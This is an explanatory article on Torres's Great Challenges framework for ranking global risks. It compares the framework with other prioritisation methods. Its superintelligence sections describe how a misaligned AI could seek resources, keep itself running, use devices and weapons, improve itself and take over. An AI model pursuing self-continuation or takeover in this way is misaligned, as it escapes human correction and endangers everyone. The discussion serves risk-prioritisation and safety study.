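# Émile P. Torres's Great Challenges Framework for Ranking Global Problems

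## What Torres proposed: three tests for a global problem

The great challenges framework is a scheme for deciding which threats to humanity deserve attention first. The American philosopher Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, proposed it in *Facing disaster* (2018), a survey article in the futures-studies journal *Foresight*. Torres calls three broad classes of risk the Great Challenges: environmental degradation, the spread of destructive power through dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as synthetic biology), and AI that exceeds humans in every cognitive domain while pursuing goals that conflict with human values.

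Torres's scheme is meant to help decide which global problems to work on first, since there are many threats to humanity and few people working on them. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh groups the ways humanity might end into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, and human-made ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that about 1,000 people work on the alignment and control of AI, and that the number for many other risks is in the tens.

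In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in calling a risk *existential* if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop. *Global catastrophic risk* is a wider category that covers any risk of serious harm on a planetary scale, even if humanity might recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild. *Effective altruism* is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and who compare causes to work out how.

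In 2018 Torres belonged to that movement and was also a longtermist, someone who thinks that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. They later left both camps and became a prominent critic. By 2018 they had written two books on the end of humanity and, in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), had raised difficulties with an early version of Bostrom's definition. Torres wanted the 2018 article to supply the big picture. It opened a special issue on existential risk, and Foresight's *Existential risk to humanity* lists nine other papers after it, most of them on much narrower subjects, such as islands as refuges or the price of food that people could produce if something blocked out the sun.

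Torres built the framework from a literature survey, so it could only include problems that other people had already written about. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, research at the time mostly dealt with sudden "knock out" events and their direct consequences, and several contributors to their collection of papers complained that slow, complex forms of collapse received too little study. The field was also very young; *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a later history by Beard and Torres, dates its emergence to the last two decades.

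Torres's selection rests on three tests: whether a problem is urgent, whether it is global, and whether it must be solved. These tests are implied by the wording of the claims in the article's abstract rather than set out in a numbered list, so the exact words matter.

### Is it urgent?

A test of urgency excludes problems that can wait. Torres writes that the three classes of risk "deserve our immediate attention" and describes the survey as covering the greatest dangers facing humanity "this century".

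Natural hazards are a good example, though the example is inferred and not Torres's own. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that all natural risks together are very unlikely to carry more than a 1 in 300 chance of human extinction per century. If that chance is spread evenly over time, the upper bound is roughly 1 in 3,000 per decade, and the next decade is no more dangerous than the one after it. An asteroid strike could be as bad as anything on Torres's list, but delaying preparation by ten years would add little risk and close off no options unless astronomers had found an object on a collision course. No natural hazard appears among the Great Challenges, which fits this reading but does not prove that urgency was the reason.

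Torres refers to dangers this century and to survival in "the coming centuries", but neither phrase sets a deadline for calling a problem urgent. A deeper ambiguity is whether urgency depends on when the harm arrives or on the last date at which anyone can do something about it. A process that would do its worst damage in 2200 but that nobody could stop after 2040 is urgent by the second standard but not the first. "Immediate attention" suggests the second, because the attention has to come now. That is probably the better standard, but it is much harder to apply, because someone has to estimate when it will be too late to act. For unprecedented events, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out, there is little data and little chance to learn from the past.

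### Is it global?

Torres presents the framework as a guide to the most pressing "global-scale risks to human survival and prosperity". The test of global scale excludes local and regional problems, however bad, such as a civil war, an earthquake, or a failing harvest in one country.

"Global" could describe a problem's causes or its effects. Climate change is global in both senses, since nearly every country contributes emissions and every country feels the effects. An engineered virus, however, might come from a single laboratory and then spread everywhere. If the test required a global cause, that virus would fail it, and so would a dangerous AI built by one company. Since Torres selects both dual-use technology and AI, we can infer that the test concerns effects. It is hard to see another reading that would include all three classes of problem.

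Even then, "global" can mean either that a harm occurs all over the world or that one connected harm reaches the whole of humanity. Road accidents are global only in the first sense. They kill people in every country, but they are a very large number of separate local events, and no plausible run of them would bring down civilisation. "Global-scale risk" presumably uses the second sense. Under the first, road accidents would pass this test and only the third would exclude them.

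### Must it be solved?

The third test, that a problem "must be solved", matters most and is the most ambiguous. The phrase could mean that the problem will arise whatever people do, or that solving it is necessary for some further goal. Torres means the second, since the claim is conditional: if humanity wishes to survive and prosper in the coming centuries, it must overcome the three Great Challenges.

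The two senses differ most clearly for technologies that people could choose not to build. Because such a technology is avoidable, its dangers might fail the test under the first sense. They pass under the second, and deciding never to build the technology would count as one way of overcoming the challenge.

Read strictly, the conditional means that humanity will not both survive and prosper if it fails on any one of the three. It does not imply that succeeding on all three would be enough, since a fourth danger, left off the list because it is less urgent or because nobody has thought of it yet, could still destroy humanity.

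Alongside this Torres makes a weaker claim, that each challenge is "sufficient to cause a significant loss of expected value in the future". Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Suppose the future is worth *V* if nothing goes wrong, and a disaster with probability *p* would destroy a fraction *f* of that value. The expected loss is then

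*p* × *f* × *V*.

A 1 per cent chance of extinction (*p* = 0.01, *f* = 1) has an expected loss of 0.01*V*, and so does a 20 per cent chance of a setback that destroys a twentieth of the future's value (*p* = 0.2, *f* = 0.05). But only the first threatens survival, and it would be odd to say that humanity must avert the second in order to go on existing. The two formulations can therefore pick out different problems, and a reader applying the third test to a new case has to choose between them.

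Torres doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as "significant", or how well people must live to count as prospering. Even extinction needs qualifying as a threshold. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only through the eventual heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. Torres's reference to the coming centuries partly addresses this for survival by giving it a rough period, but it doesn't help define prosperity.

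### A shortlist without an order

Each test is a yes/no question, and a problem makes the list only if the answer to all three is yes. A strong yes on one question cannot make up for a no on another. The framework differs in this way from the scoring methods common in effective altruism, where a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another.

In an invented example, seawater is seeping into the wells of a coastal city of two million people and will make the water undrinkable in eight years. The problem is urgent, but it fails the second test because the harm stays within one region, so it isn't global. It also fails the third, which is about humanity as a whole. The city's people must solve the problem if they want to stay, but humanity could survive and prosper without the city. In a second version, salt is creeping into every major source of fresh water on Earth, but it will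 take three thousand years to ruin them and will be just as easy to stop a century from now as it is today. This problem is global and humanity must eventually solve it, so it fails only the test of urgency.

The tests sort problems by what is at stake for humanity as a whole. Many problems that fail them are still important and worth a donor's money, and the city's problem may be one of them.

The example also suggests that the second test may be partly redundant. On the reading that best fits Torres's list, a problem that humanity must solve to survive affects all of humanity, so any problem that passes the third test also passes the second. The global test is still useful as a quick first screen, because it is much easier to see that a harm is local than to work out whether civilisation could withstand it, but selection depends mostly on urgency and necessity.

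The tests cannot rank the problems that pass them. Two problems can both pass even if one leaves five years for action and the other fifty. Torres doesn't rank the three Great Challenges in the paper's abstract either. Environmental degradation is listed first, but nothing there suggests that it matters most. Torres claims that each challenge is sufficient for a significant loss, but the sizes of those losses could still differ a hundredfold.

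The framework has only two ranks, with the three Great Challenges above all other problems. After examining the Great Challenges, Torres outlines "a handful of additional issues" that could complicate attempts to overcome them. These issues matter at least partly because they affect the main three.

### An earlier filter

Before Torres, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had cut a long list of dangers down to a short one in *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), written for the Global Challenges Foundation. The risk researcher Seth Baum helped with the selection method, and he and Armstrong were also among Torres's co-authors on another paper in the *Foresight* issue. Pamlin and Armstrong used "infinite impact" to mean either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into a state of great suffering, with no recovery. They thought each of the twelve risks was unlikely to cause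 this directly, but large enough to push social and ecological systems past a threshold from which it could follow.

Their rules for leaving a candidate out are explicit. The executive summary, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, gives three reasons, any one of which was enough:

- The impact is too limited, as with tsunamis and chemical pollution.
- No effective countermeasure exists, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst, a violent release of radiation in space.
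- Other risks on the list already cover it. Population growth, for instance, worsens climate change and ecological collapse but has no direct large-scale impact of its own.

Excluding a problem that meets any of three conditions is the same as including only problems that meet none of them, so the two filters have the same logical form, but their conditions differ. The rule on limited impact roughly matches Torres's second and third tests combined. The rule on overlap resembles the line Torres draws between the Great Challenges and the issues that complicate them. The three tests have no clear equivalent to the rule on countermeasures. Humanity might have no means of solving a problem that it must solve to survive, and a framework meant to direct scarce effort should address such cases. Torres may be assuming that any problem humanity must overcome is one it can overcome.

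Pamlin and Armstrong did not use urgency as a test. Their list includes major asteroid impacts and super-volcanoes, in a category for events whose basic probability is beyond human control but whose consequences people can influence. Neither hazard is among Torres's three problems. Pamlin and Armstrong's list has twelve entries to Torres's three partly because Torres uses broader categories. Environmental degradation, for example, covers both extreme climate change and ecological catastrophe, which they list separately.

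The earlier project also partly addressed the weakness of a literature survey. Besides searching academic work for estimates of impact, Pamlin and Armstrong checked their candidates against the priorities of leading organisations and held two workshops, one in Oxford with risk experts and one in London with people from finance. The participants removed no risks and added one, the collapse of the global system. The summary also contains rough first estimates of probability, described there as placeholders. Such estimates are weak evidence, but readers can use them to rank the risks.

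## The three problems that pass, and the place of AI among them

### Environmental degradation

Climate change and the worldwide loss of biodiversity make up the first Great Challenge, which is the hardest of the three to connect to human extinction. Torres thinks most of the danger is indirect. In *Agential Risks*, a paper about who or what might cause an existential catastrophe, Torres (2016) called both problems "context risks". They are slow by-products of industry whose main effect is to make almost every other risk worse. Both lower the "conflict thresholds" that keep the peace among states and armed groups, so old disputes grow and new ones start, which makes it more dangerous to keep nuclear weapons or engineer viruses.

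Torres also describes a stranger route, in which ecoterrorists might attack humanity on nature's behalf. To introduce this group, Torres cites a 52 per cent fall in the world's wild vertebrates between 1970 and 2010 and the start of a sixth mass extinction, caused almost entirely by humans. Torres expected the threat from ecoterrorists to grow in the coming decades, which would make the first challenge a cause of the second.

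The evidence that the planet was warming was already strong. *Biodiversity Loss and the Doomsday Clock* (Common Dreams, 2016) reported that fourteen of the hottest years on record had come after 2000. It is much harder to establish that a hotter planet would lead to war, and that such a war would end civilisation.

Environmental degradation is plainly global, and it is urgent if urgency depends on the last date for action, since nobody can restore a species once it is lost. It is less clear that humanity must solve it to survive. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that even if 99 per cent of species died out, people would probably track and manage the few that kept them alive, and the result would look more like a farming disaster than a sudden ecological catastrophe. It adds that only something worse, such as a war or a bioweapon, could cause losses on that scale. This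 is a good argument against ecological collapse directly causing human extinction, but it is less relevant to Torres's claim about context, where the dispute is over how much ecological damage adds to other risks. Torres's condition also covers prospering as well as surviving, and environmental degradation meets that part of it far more easily.

### Destructive power in many hands

Torres argues that lone attackers did limited damage in the past because they had limited means. Dual-use technologies are changing that, since many are becoming more powerful and some are also becoming easier for small groups and individuals to get. The gene-editing technique CRISPR might help scientists cure diseases but might also help a terrorist make a designer pathogen.

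The number of people with access matters as much as the power of the tool. If *n* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a small independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is, for illustration, one in a million, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year with a thousand such people and nearly 10 per cent a year with a hundred thousand, even though no individual is more dangerous.

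Torres's evidence that such people exist is mostly historical. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had lost a long zoning dispute, used an armoured bulldozer to knock down buildings in the local town for more than two hours, then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what someone like Heemeyer might do with much better equipment and a grudge against civilisation. The question is fair, but Heemeyer attacked one town, and it is conjecture that someone like him would attack the whole world.

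Nick Bostrom has made a similar argument, the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued technological progress without safeguards will eventually put the means of catastrophe within reach of malicious people. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe. Torres partly agrees, because anyone who deliberately set out to kill every human would have to be willing to die too, which rules out most states and political terrorists. But Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists three other goals to worry about: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, and triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war.

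Torres's better reply is the suggestion in *Agential Risks* that far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose. If so, the danger grows with the number of laboratories, even if hardly anyone in them has bad intentions.

The second challenge passes the urgency test because a dangerous method is hard to withdraw once it has spread, and the global test because a pathogen can travel everywhere from one place. It must be solved if some of these tools could end civilisation and enough people will eventually have them.

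Nuclear war is hard to classify. In 2016 Torres used uranium centrifuges, which can supply power stations or bombs, as an example of dual use, which would put nuclear weapons in the second class. But the 2018 wording refers to emerging technologies that distribute destructive capabilities "across society", while nuclear weapons are decades old and belong to states. In *Guest editorial*, their 2019 introduction to the *Foresight* issue, Häggström and Rhodes describe the class more broadly as the proliferation of increasingly powerful weapons technologies, and nuclear weapons fit that description well. They also fit Torres's idea of context, since a hotter world with more conflict raises the chance that someone uses them.

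In 2016 Torres called natural hazards humanity's "cosmic risk background", describing them as having no direct connection to human activity, except that technology might help prevent them. Häggström and Rhodes report that research has tended to find that human-made risks are larger than natural ones over a period of about a century.

### Misaligned superintelligence

The third challenge has the most direct path to extinction. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could destroy humanity without hating anyone. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) compares this to builders destroying ant colonies because they want houses where the ants live and are much more powerful than the ants.

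Torres begins by defining intelligence as the ability to find the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. On this definition, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, however pointless it looks to people, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Torres then argues that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, which is known as *instrumental convergence*. For example, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would need atoms, and it could take them from human bodies.

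The system would also need some way to act on the world. Torres wrote in 2017 that it could use any electronic device or process within reach, including laboratory equipment, nuclear warning systems and the global economy. In *Agential Risks* they had made the stronger claim that a superintelligence, like a human terrorist, poses no direct threat without a tool. The third challenge therefore partly depends on the second, because a misaligned AI might use any dangerous laboratory or weapon, although Torres adds that it could also build its own tools.

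Speed is also part of the threat. If a computer ran a simulated human brain a million times faster than a biological one, a year of thinking would take about 31.5 seconds. The eight years that Torres allows for earning a PhD would take a little over four minutes. But only the thinking would be faster, so an experiment on living cells would still take as long as the cells took to grow.

Giving such a system the right goals is difficult because people leave much unsaid when they make requests. An AI told to eliminate human sadness might eliminate humans. Torres adds that getting values 90 per cent right may not be enough, just as dialling nine correct digits out of ten doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. This comparison assumes that every part of human values is essential, like every digit in a phone number. Values may instead be more like a map, which is still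 useful with a few mistakes, and much of the dispute is about which comparison fits better.

Torres wrote the 2017 article to rebut Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*, who had argued that AI is not an existential threat. Shermer expected progress to be incremental, leaving enough time to see a superintelligence coming. Torres replied that AI differs from other technologies because AI systems can create better AI systems. A program whose goal was to design more intelligent programs could set off a feedback loop called *recursive self-improvement*, in which its intelligence might rise exponentially.

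A later paper in the *Foresight* issue supports Shermer's view on speed. According to Häggström and Rhodes, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg distinguish intelligence from the more general notion of *techne* and argue that a very rapid machine takeover is implausible. If they are right, people might have time to notice a badly aligned system and correct it. A solution would then be less urgent, but the danger would be just as global, and humanity would still have to deal with it eventually.

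### The deadline for solving it

Nobody had built a superintelligence in 2018, but the problem was already urgent because it has to be solved in advance. Torres (2019), in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, argues that people must solve the "control problem", making sure a smarter-than-human AI benefits humanity, before anyone builds the first artificial general intelligence. Otherwise, Torres argues, the default outcome could be the death of everyone.

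If such a system will arrive in year *T* and solving the control problem takes *L* years, the work must begin by *T* − *L*. Neither number is known, but Torres had reason to think *L* was large. They believed humanity might have to settle what its values should be, which philosophers have failed to agree on for more than 2,500 years.

The best evidence on *T* came from surveys. *Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk* gives the results of one from 2014, which 29 of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists answered. Their median forecasts were a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2024, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. If *L* were twenty years, people would have to start preparing by 2030 to be ready by 2050, and would have had to start by 2004 to be ready by 2024. On these figures, the problem was already urgent in 2018, even though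 the technology was probably decades away.

Torres overstated this evidence in 2017, writing that surveys suggested human-level AI would "almost certainly" exist by the end of the century. But in the 2014 survey, the *mean* date for a 90 per cent chance was 2168, and 17 per cent of respondents said they would never be that confident. Torres had been more careful in *Agential Risks*, which called such predictions notoriously inaccurate and said that its thesis held regardless of when the AI arrived. That is true of the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous, but arguing that it deserves attention now requires at least a rough range of dates.

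Some later writers expect superintelligence much sooner. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues imagine AI overtaking the best human AI researchers in 2027, with superintelligence following within months. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer. But if *L* is twenty years, people would have needed to start by 2020 even if superintelligence arrived in 2040, so someone who rejects the 2027 date can still consider the problem urgent.

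### AI as the way out

Torres warned that superintelligence might kill everyone, but argued at the same time that humanity may need one. *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) starts from the second Great Challenge, which is that dual-use technologies are giving private groups and individuals unprecedented destructive power. Some scholars respond that states should become slightly less liberal and put their citizens under mass surveillance. Torres objects that the same spread of power is undermining states' ability to enforce the law, so a government may become unable to act on what its surveillance uncovers.

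Surveillance also produces false positives, a problem Torres discussed in a podcast interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019). As a hypothetical example, if there were a thousand would-be mass murderers among eight billion people, a system that judged 99.9 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent correctly would catch 999 of the thousand. It would also flag about eight million innocent people, so only about one suspect in eight thousand would be guilty.

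Torres concludes that the only plausible escape, at least from our present vantage point, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. This one would be based on a new "post-singularity social contract". Torres sees this as a further reason to prioritise the control problem, since solving it would remove the threat from AI and also make possible a government able to contain the threat from everyone else.

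This gives AI a special place among the three challenges. The framework doesn't rank them, but the chapter implies that work on AI control could help with two at once, and that the second challenge may have no other solution. That conclusion depends on there being no alternative to AI. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether we must assume that technological development will continue, and the podcast interview also discussed no longer creating dangerous technologies. Stopping might be very hard, but it is not obviously harder than building a benevolent machine and persuading the world to let it govern.

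Building a superintelligence to prevent catastrophe could itself cause one. Suppose dual-use technology brings a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Waiting ten years for a friendly superintelligence would then add a little under 5 percentage points of risk. Waiting is better if ten years of safety research would cut the chance of building a misaligned one by 10 points, but worse if it would cut that chance by only 2. This calculation should also account for arms races between states, which Torres argues would almost certainly compromise safety precautions and could prove fatal to the whole species. The case for a superintelligent government is therefore a case for building one safely, and it could do harm if states took it as a reason to hurry.

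### How unequal the three may be

Häggström and Rhodes report that Torres wants people to understand and handle the three kinds of risk jointly. The "additional issues" that could complicate the Great Challenges presumably matter for the same reason. An AI arms race would be one such issue, and overpopulation would be another. In the same issue of *Foresight*, Karin Kuhlemann places overpopulation at the core of the gradual risks that tend to be overlooked in favor of more dramatic scenarios.

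Torres puts AI and climate change in the same top rank, but Toby Ord's estimates of their risks differ greatly. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. These are personal judgements, which nobody could calculate from a record of past catastrophes. If they are even roughly right, though, the direct risk from AI is about a hundred times that from climate change.

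Torres's idea of context risks could narrow that gap considerably. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics add up to about 13 per cent. If stopping climate change made the world calm enough to reduce both by a twentieth, the total would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times Ord's direct estimate for climate change. Climate change would still rank well behind AI. The one-twentieth is also a guess, and if the true figure were one-thousandth, the indirect effect would be smaller than the direct one.

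## How the tests compare with scale, tractability and neglectedness

A donor who knows how dangerous each problem is still doesn't know which one to fund. A very large problem may already have as much money as people can usefully spend on it, or more money may make no difference. Effective altruists usually handle this by comparing problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness (the ITN framework). Torres presumably knew the method, but the article's abstract doesn't mention it. The comparison below is a reconstruction and not Torres's own.

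### How the ITN framework works

*ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In his informal version, a funder would look for causes that were very important, seemed open to progress and had few other funders, without having to put a number on any of these.

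Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the framework into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it. The formula has three factors:

- *Scale* = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- *Solvability* (tractability) = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- *Neglectedness* = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When someone multiplies the three, "percentage of the problem solved" cancels out, because it is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way, which leaves

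good done ÷ extra dollar.

This is the *marginal value* of a problem, the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what people already spend. The fraction for neglectedness measures the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the total budget. An extra $1 million is a 10 per cent increase for a problem that receives $10 million, but 0.1 per cent for one that receives $1 billion.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* replaces the multiplication with scores that users add, where every two points represent a factor of ten. If one problem's total is at least four points higher than another's, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring problem is better to work on. It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call.

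### A case where the two methods disagree

In this invented example, Problem A threatens all of humanity and passes Torres's three tests: it is urgent, it is global and it must be solved. Problem B is a serious regional problem that fails the last two tests.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving it | 1,000 units | 200 units |
| Current funding | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share solved by a 1% rise in funding | 0.1% | 0.1% |
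| Rise in funding from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share solved by that $1 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| Good done by that $1 million | 0.1 units | 2 units |

Torres's framework puts problem A in the top rank but not problem B. On the ITN framework, the next $1 million does twenty times as much good if it goes to B instead of A. A factor of twenty is only about 2.6 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which makes the comparison a close call.

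The two methods disagree because Torres wants to know what humanity as a whole must deal with, while the ITN framework is for finding out where the next dollar or worker would do the most good. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, an extra dollar's value is proportional to a problem's scale divided by its current funding, so the best split gives each problem money in proportion to its scale. A planner who controlled all $1.01 billion would therefore put about $842 million into A and $168 million into B. A should get five times as much money as B in total, but B should get the next dollar because it is so far short of its share. Once donors had moved about $158 million from A to B, moving any more would reduce the total benefit.

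In the title of a 2017 post listed in *ITN framework*, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours similarly wrote that if a problem is harder, humanity should sometimes invest more in it, though any one person should be less inclined to work on it. 80,000 Hours also recommends that a large group working together spread out over several problems and think about the ideal allocation of the whole group. Torres's question is closer to the one such a group faces than to the one an individual donor faces.

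### Which criteria match

Torres's test of global scale overlaps with scale in the ITN framework, since a harm that reaches everyone is usually large. But the ITN framework also counts local benefits. In its rubric for scale, 80,000 Hours gives 8 points to removing land-use restrictions in major American cities, an issue that Torres's test would exclude.

Necessity has no direct counterpart. Very large scale comes closest, but no score makes solving a problem compulsory. The same rubric gives curing cancer 12 points, as many as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent, so a cancer charity could rank above work on extinction if it were more neglected or easier to make progress on. For Torres, humanity has to survive, and no benefit elsewhere, however large, can make up for failing to. This avoids having to decide how many cancer cures are worth a given cut in extinction risk, and 80,000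 Hours concedes that such comparisons are extremely uncertain. But a donor choosing between a tiny reduction in extinction risk and a cure for cancer still has to compare the two.

Urgency has no counterpart in the formula either, although several people have tried to find room for it.

None of Torres's tests covers tractability or neglectedness. A problem can be a Great Challenge however much funding it receives, and whether or not anyone has a plausible idea for solving it.

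### Can the ITN framework account for urgency?

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, jackchang110 (2023) suggested that people could still work on animal welfare in five hundred years, whereas AI safety and biological risks could not wait. A commenter, Pablo, replied that urgency is useful for finding promising problems but shouldn't be a fourth factor. If the existing three were multiplied by a fourth, the units would no longer cancel to good done per dollar unless one of the others changed too.

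Another approach is to treat urgency as part of neglectedness. In a 2025 answer to *How to factor urgency when comparing problems?*, the forum user MichaelStJules proposed counting the resources people will spend on a problem in the future as well as those they spend now. Suppose two equally bad problems each receive $10 million a year, but people must solve the first within five years and the second within fifty. They look equally neglected today, but by their deadlines the first will have received $50 million and the second $500 million, so the urgent problem is ten times as neglected.

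Toby Ord's argument in *The Precipice*, which a commenter quoted to jackchang110, also covers tractability. Ord expects humanity to have more resources for later risks and a clearer idea of what to do about them, so work on them today is more likely to go in the wrong direction. Later risks are therefore less neglected and harder to make progress on now. Ord also prioritizes risks that would strike suddenly or without much warning, since slow ones give the public and policymakers more time to react.

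Urgency can't be treated as part of scale, because a deadline can change the order in which you should act without making any benefit larger. A case Charlie Guthmann imagined in the same discussion shows this. Button *a* creates 1 unit of good and works only this year, while button *b* creates 2 units and works this year or next. You can press only one button a year, and each button only once. If you press *b* first, you lose the chance to press *a*, and the total is 2. If you press *a* first and *b* next year, the total is 3.

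Another commenter, Stan Pinsent, suggested comparing *counterfactual* impact, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. This gives the right answer for the buttons, because if you would press *b* next year anyway, pressing it now adds nothing, while pressing *a* now adds 1.

Urgency can fit into the ITN framework if people count future effort, including their own, but they have to predict that effort. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort later, and its table for scoring neglectedness uses current spending and staff. Two problems with the same budget will therefore get the same score, even if one has a deadline next year. A separate test of urgency, like Torres's, makes that mistake easier to notice.

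### Is neglectedness overrated?

*Against neglectedness*, which the forum user Arepo posted in 2017, argues that effective altruists give neglectedness too much weight. It objects, among other things, that the formula breaks down when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because the first dollar is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this in practice by assuming that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise.

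The more serious objection concerns diminishing returns, the reason for caring about neglectedness. The usual argument is that people take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. Arepo replies that charities often don't do this, so a well-funded field can still have excellent opportunities that nobody has taken. On a Wikipedia list of 76 animal charities based in the UK, Arepo counted only four that seemed to focus on factory farming.

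Returns may also fail to diminish because a problem is what Arepo calls "clustered", meaning that work on it does little or no good until somebody solves the whole problem. Eradicating a disease is one example, and building a safe AI may be another, if an almost-safe one would still be fatal. In the table above, the extra $1 million solves 1 per cent of Problem B and does 2 units of good. If B were clustered, solving that 1 per cent would do no good until other people solved the rest.

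80,000 Hours partly answers this by scoring a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10 per cent reduction in it. An extra $1 million that raised the chance of solving B by one percentage point would again be worth 2 units. But this doesn't show that early money raises that chance more than later money does. If early money has no such advantage, a crowded problem may be as good a choice as a neglected one. According to *ITN framework*, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed replacing neglectedness with *leverage*, which allows for returns that stay constant or increase.

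Arepo also finds it strange to treat government spending on climate change as a reason to stay away, since an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid a field because it had just received a lot of money. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because an entrepreneur can profit by taking customers from a rival, but a donor achieves nothing by paying for what another donor would have paid for anyway.

Replying in the comments, 80,000 Hours accepted that such complications probably narrow the difference between AI safety and climate change, but denied that they reverse the order. It also pointed out that the framework has an extra score for personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between problems. That seems a fair defence of the ranking, though not of dismissing a problem just because it isn't neglected.

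### Necessary problems that more money may not help

The matching objection to Torres is that a problem can pass all three tests and still be a poor use of the next dollar.

A Great Challenge might be intractable. 80,000 Hours uses ageing to show that a problem can be huge and neglected without being a good choice to work on. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes try to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think the task is extremely hard. If a Great Challenge were impossible to solve, the money would do more good if it were spent on improving people's lives in the meantime.

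Torres could reply that nobody knows which problems are impossible until people research them, and 80,000 Hours itself counts finding this out as a benefit of working on problems that few have tried. When humanity's survival is at stake, even a small chance of success may justify the work. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an estimate of tractability, so it is an argument for adding that factor to Torres's tests.

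A problem that is necessary to work on might already have enough money. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so 80,000 Hours thinks it is less likely to be a top opportunity for future donors. It still belongs on a list of work that humanity must continue, even though someone deciding where to give a million dollars may leave it out.

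A problem's ranking also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to do better in its framework than broad ones, so malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole. Torres's Great Challenges are about as broad as problems can be, and "environmental degradation" probably includes some projects with plenty of money and others with almost none. A donor could use Torres's tests to choose the class and the ITN framework to choose a project within it. Effective altruists have been moving towards the second kind of comparison, and *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the movement's research now compares interventions within a cause.

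### Which problems can wait for better AI?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, offers a more detailed way to judge urgency. It argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Its "grand challenges" (distinct from Torres's Great Challenges) are developments in that period that would force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. They include an AI takeover and new weapons of mass destruction, which Torres also counts as Great Challenges, as well as dictatorships that rely on AI, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

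The paper responds to a sceptic who thinks that only alignment needs work today. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems for us. The paper agrees that some of these problems can be left to AI. There is limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, and most people have little need to prepare for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

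But other problems will arise before any AI can solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. If that group also controlled a later superintelligence, that AI could not restore the balance of power.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. The paper predicts major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and the most recent significant one has lasted nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, but the people handling it would have thought no faster.

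Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, so both have a reason to sign a deal to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason.

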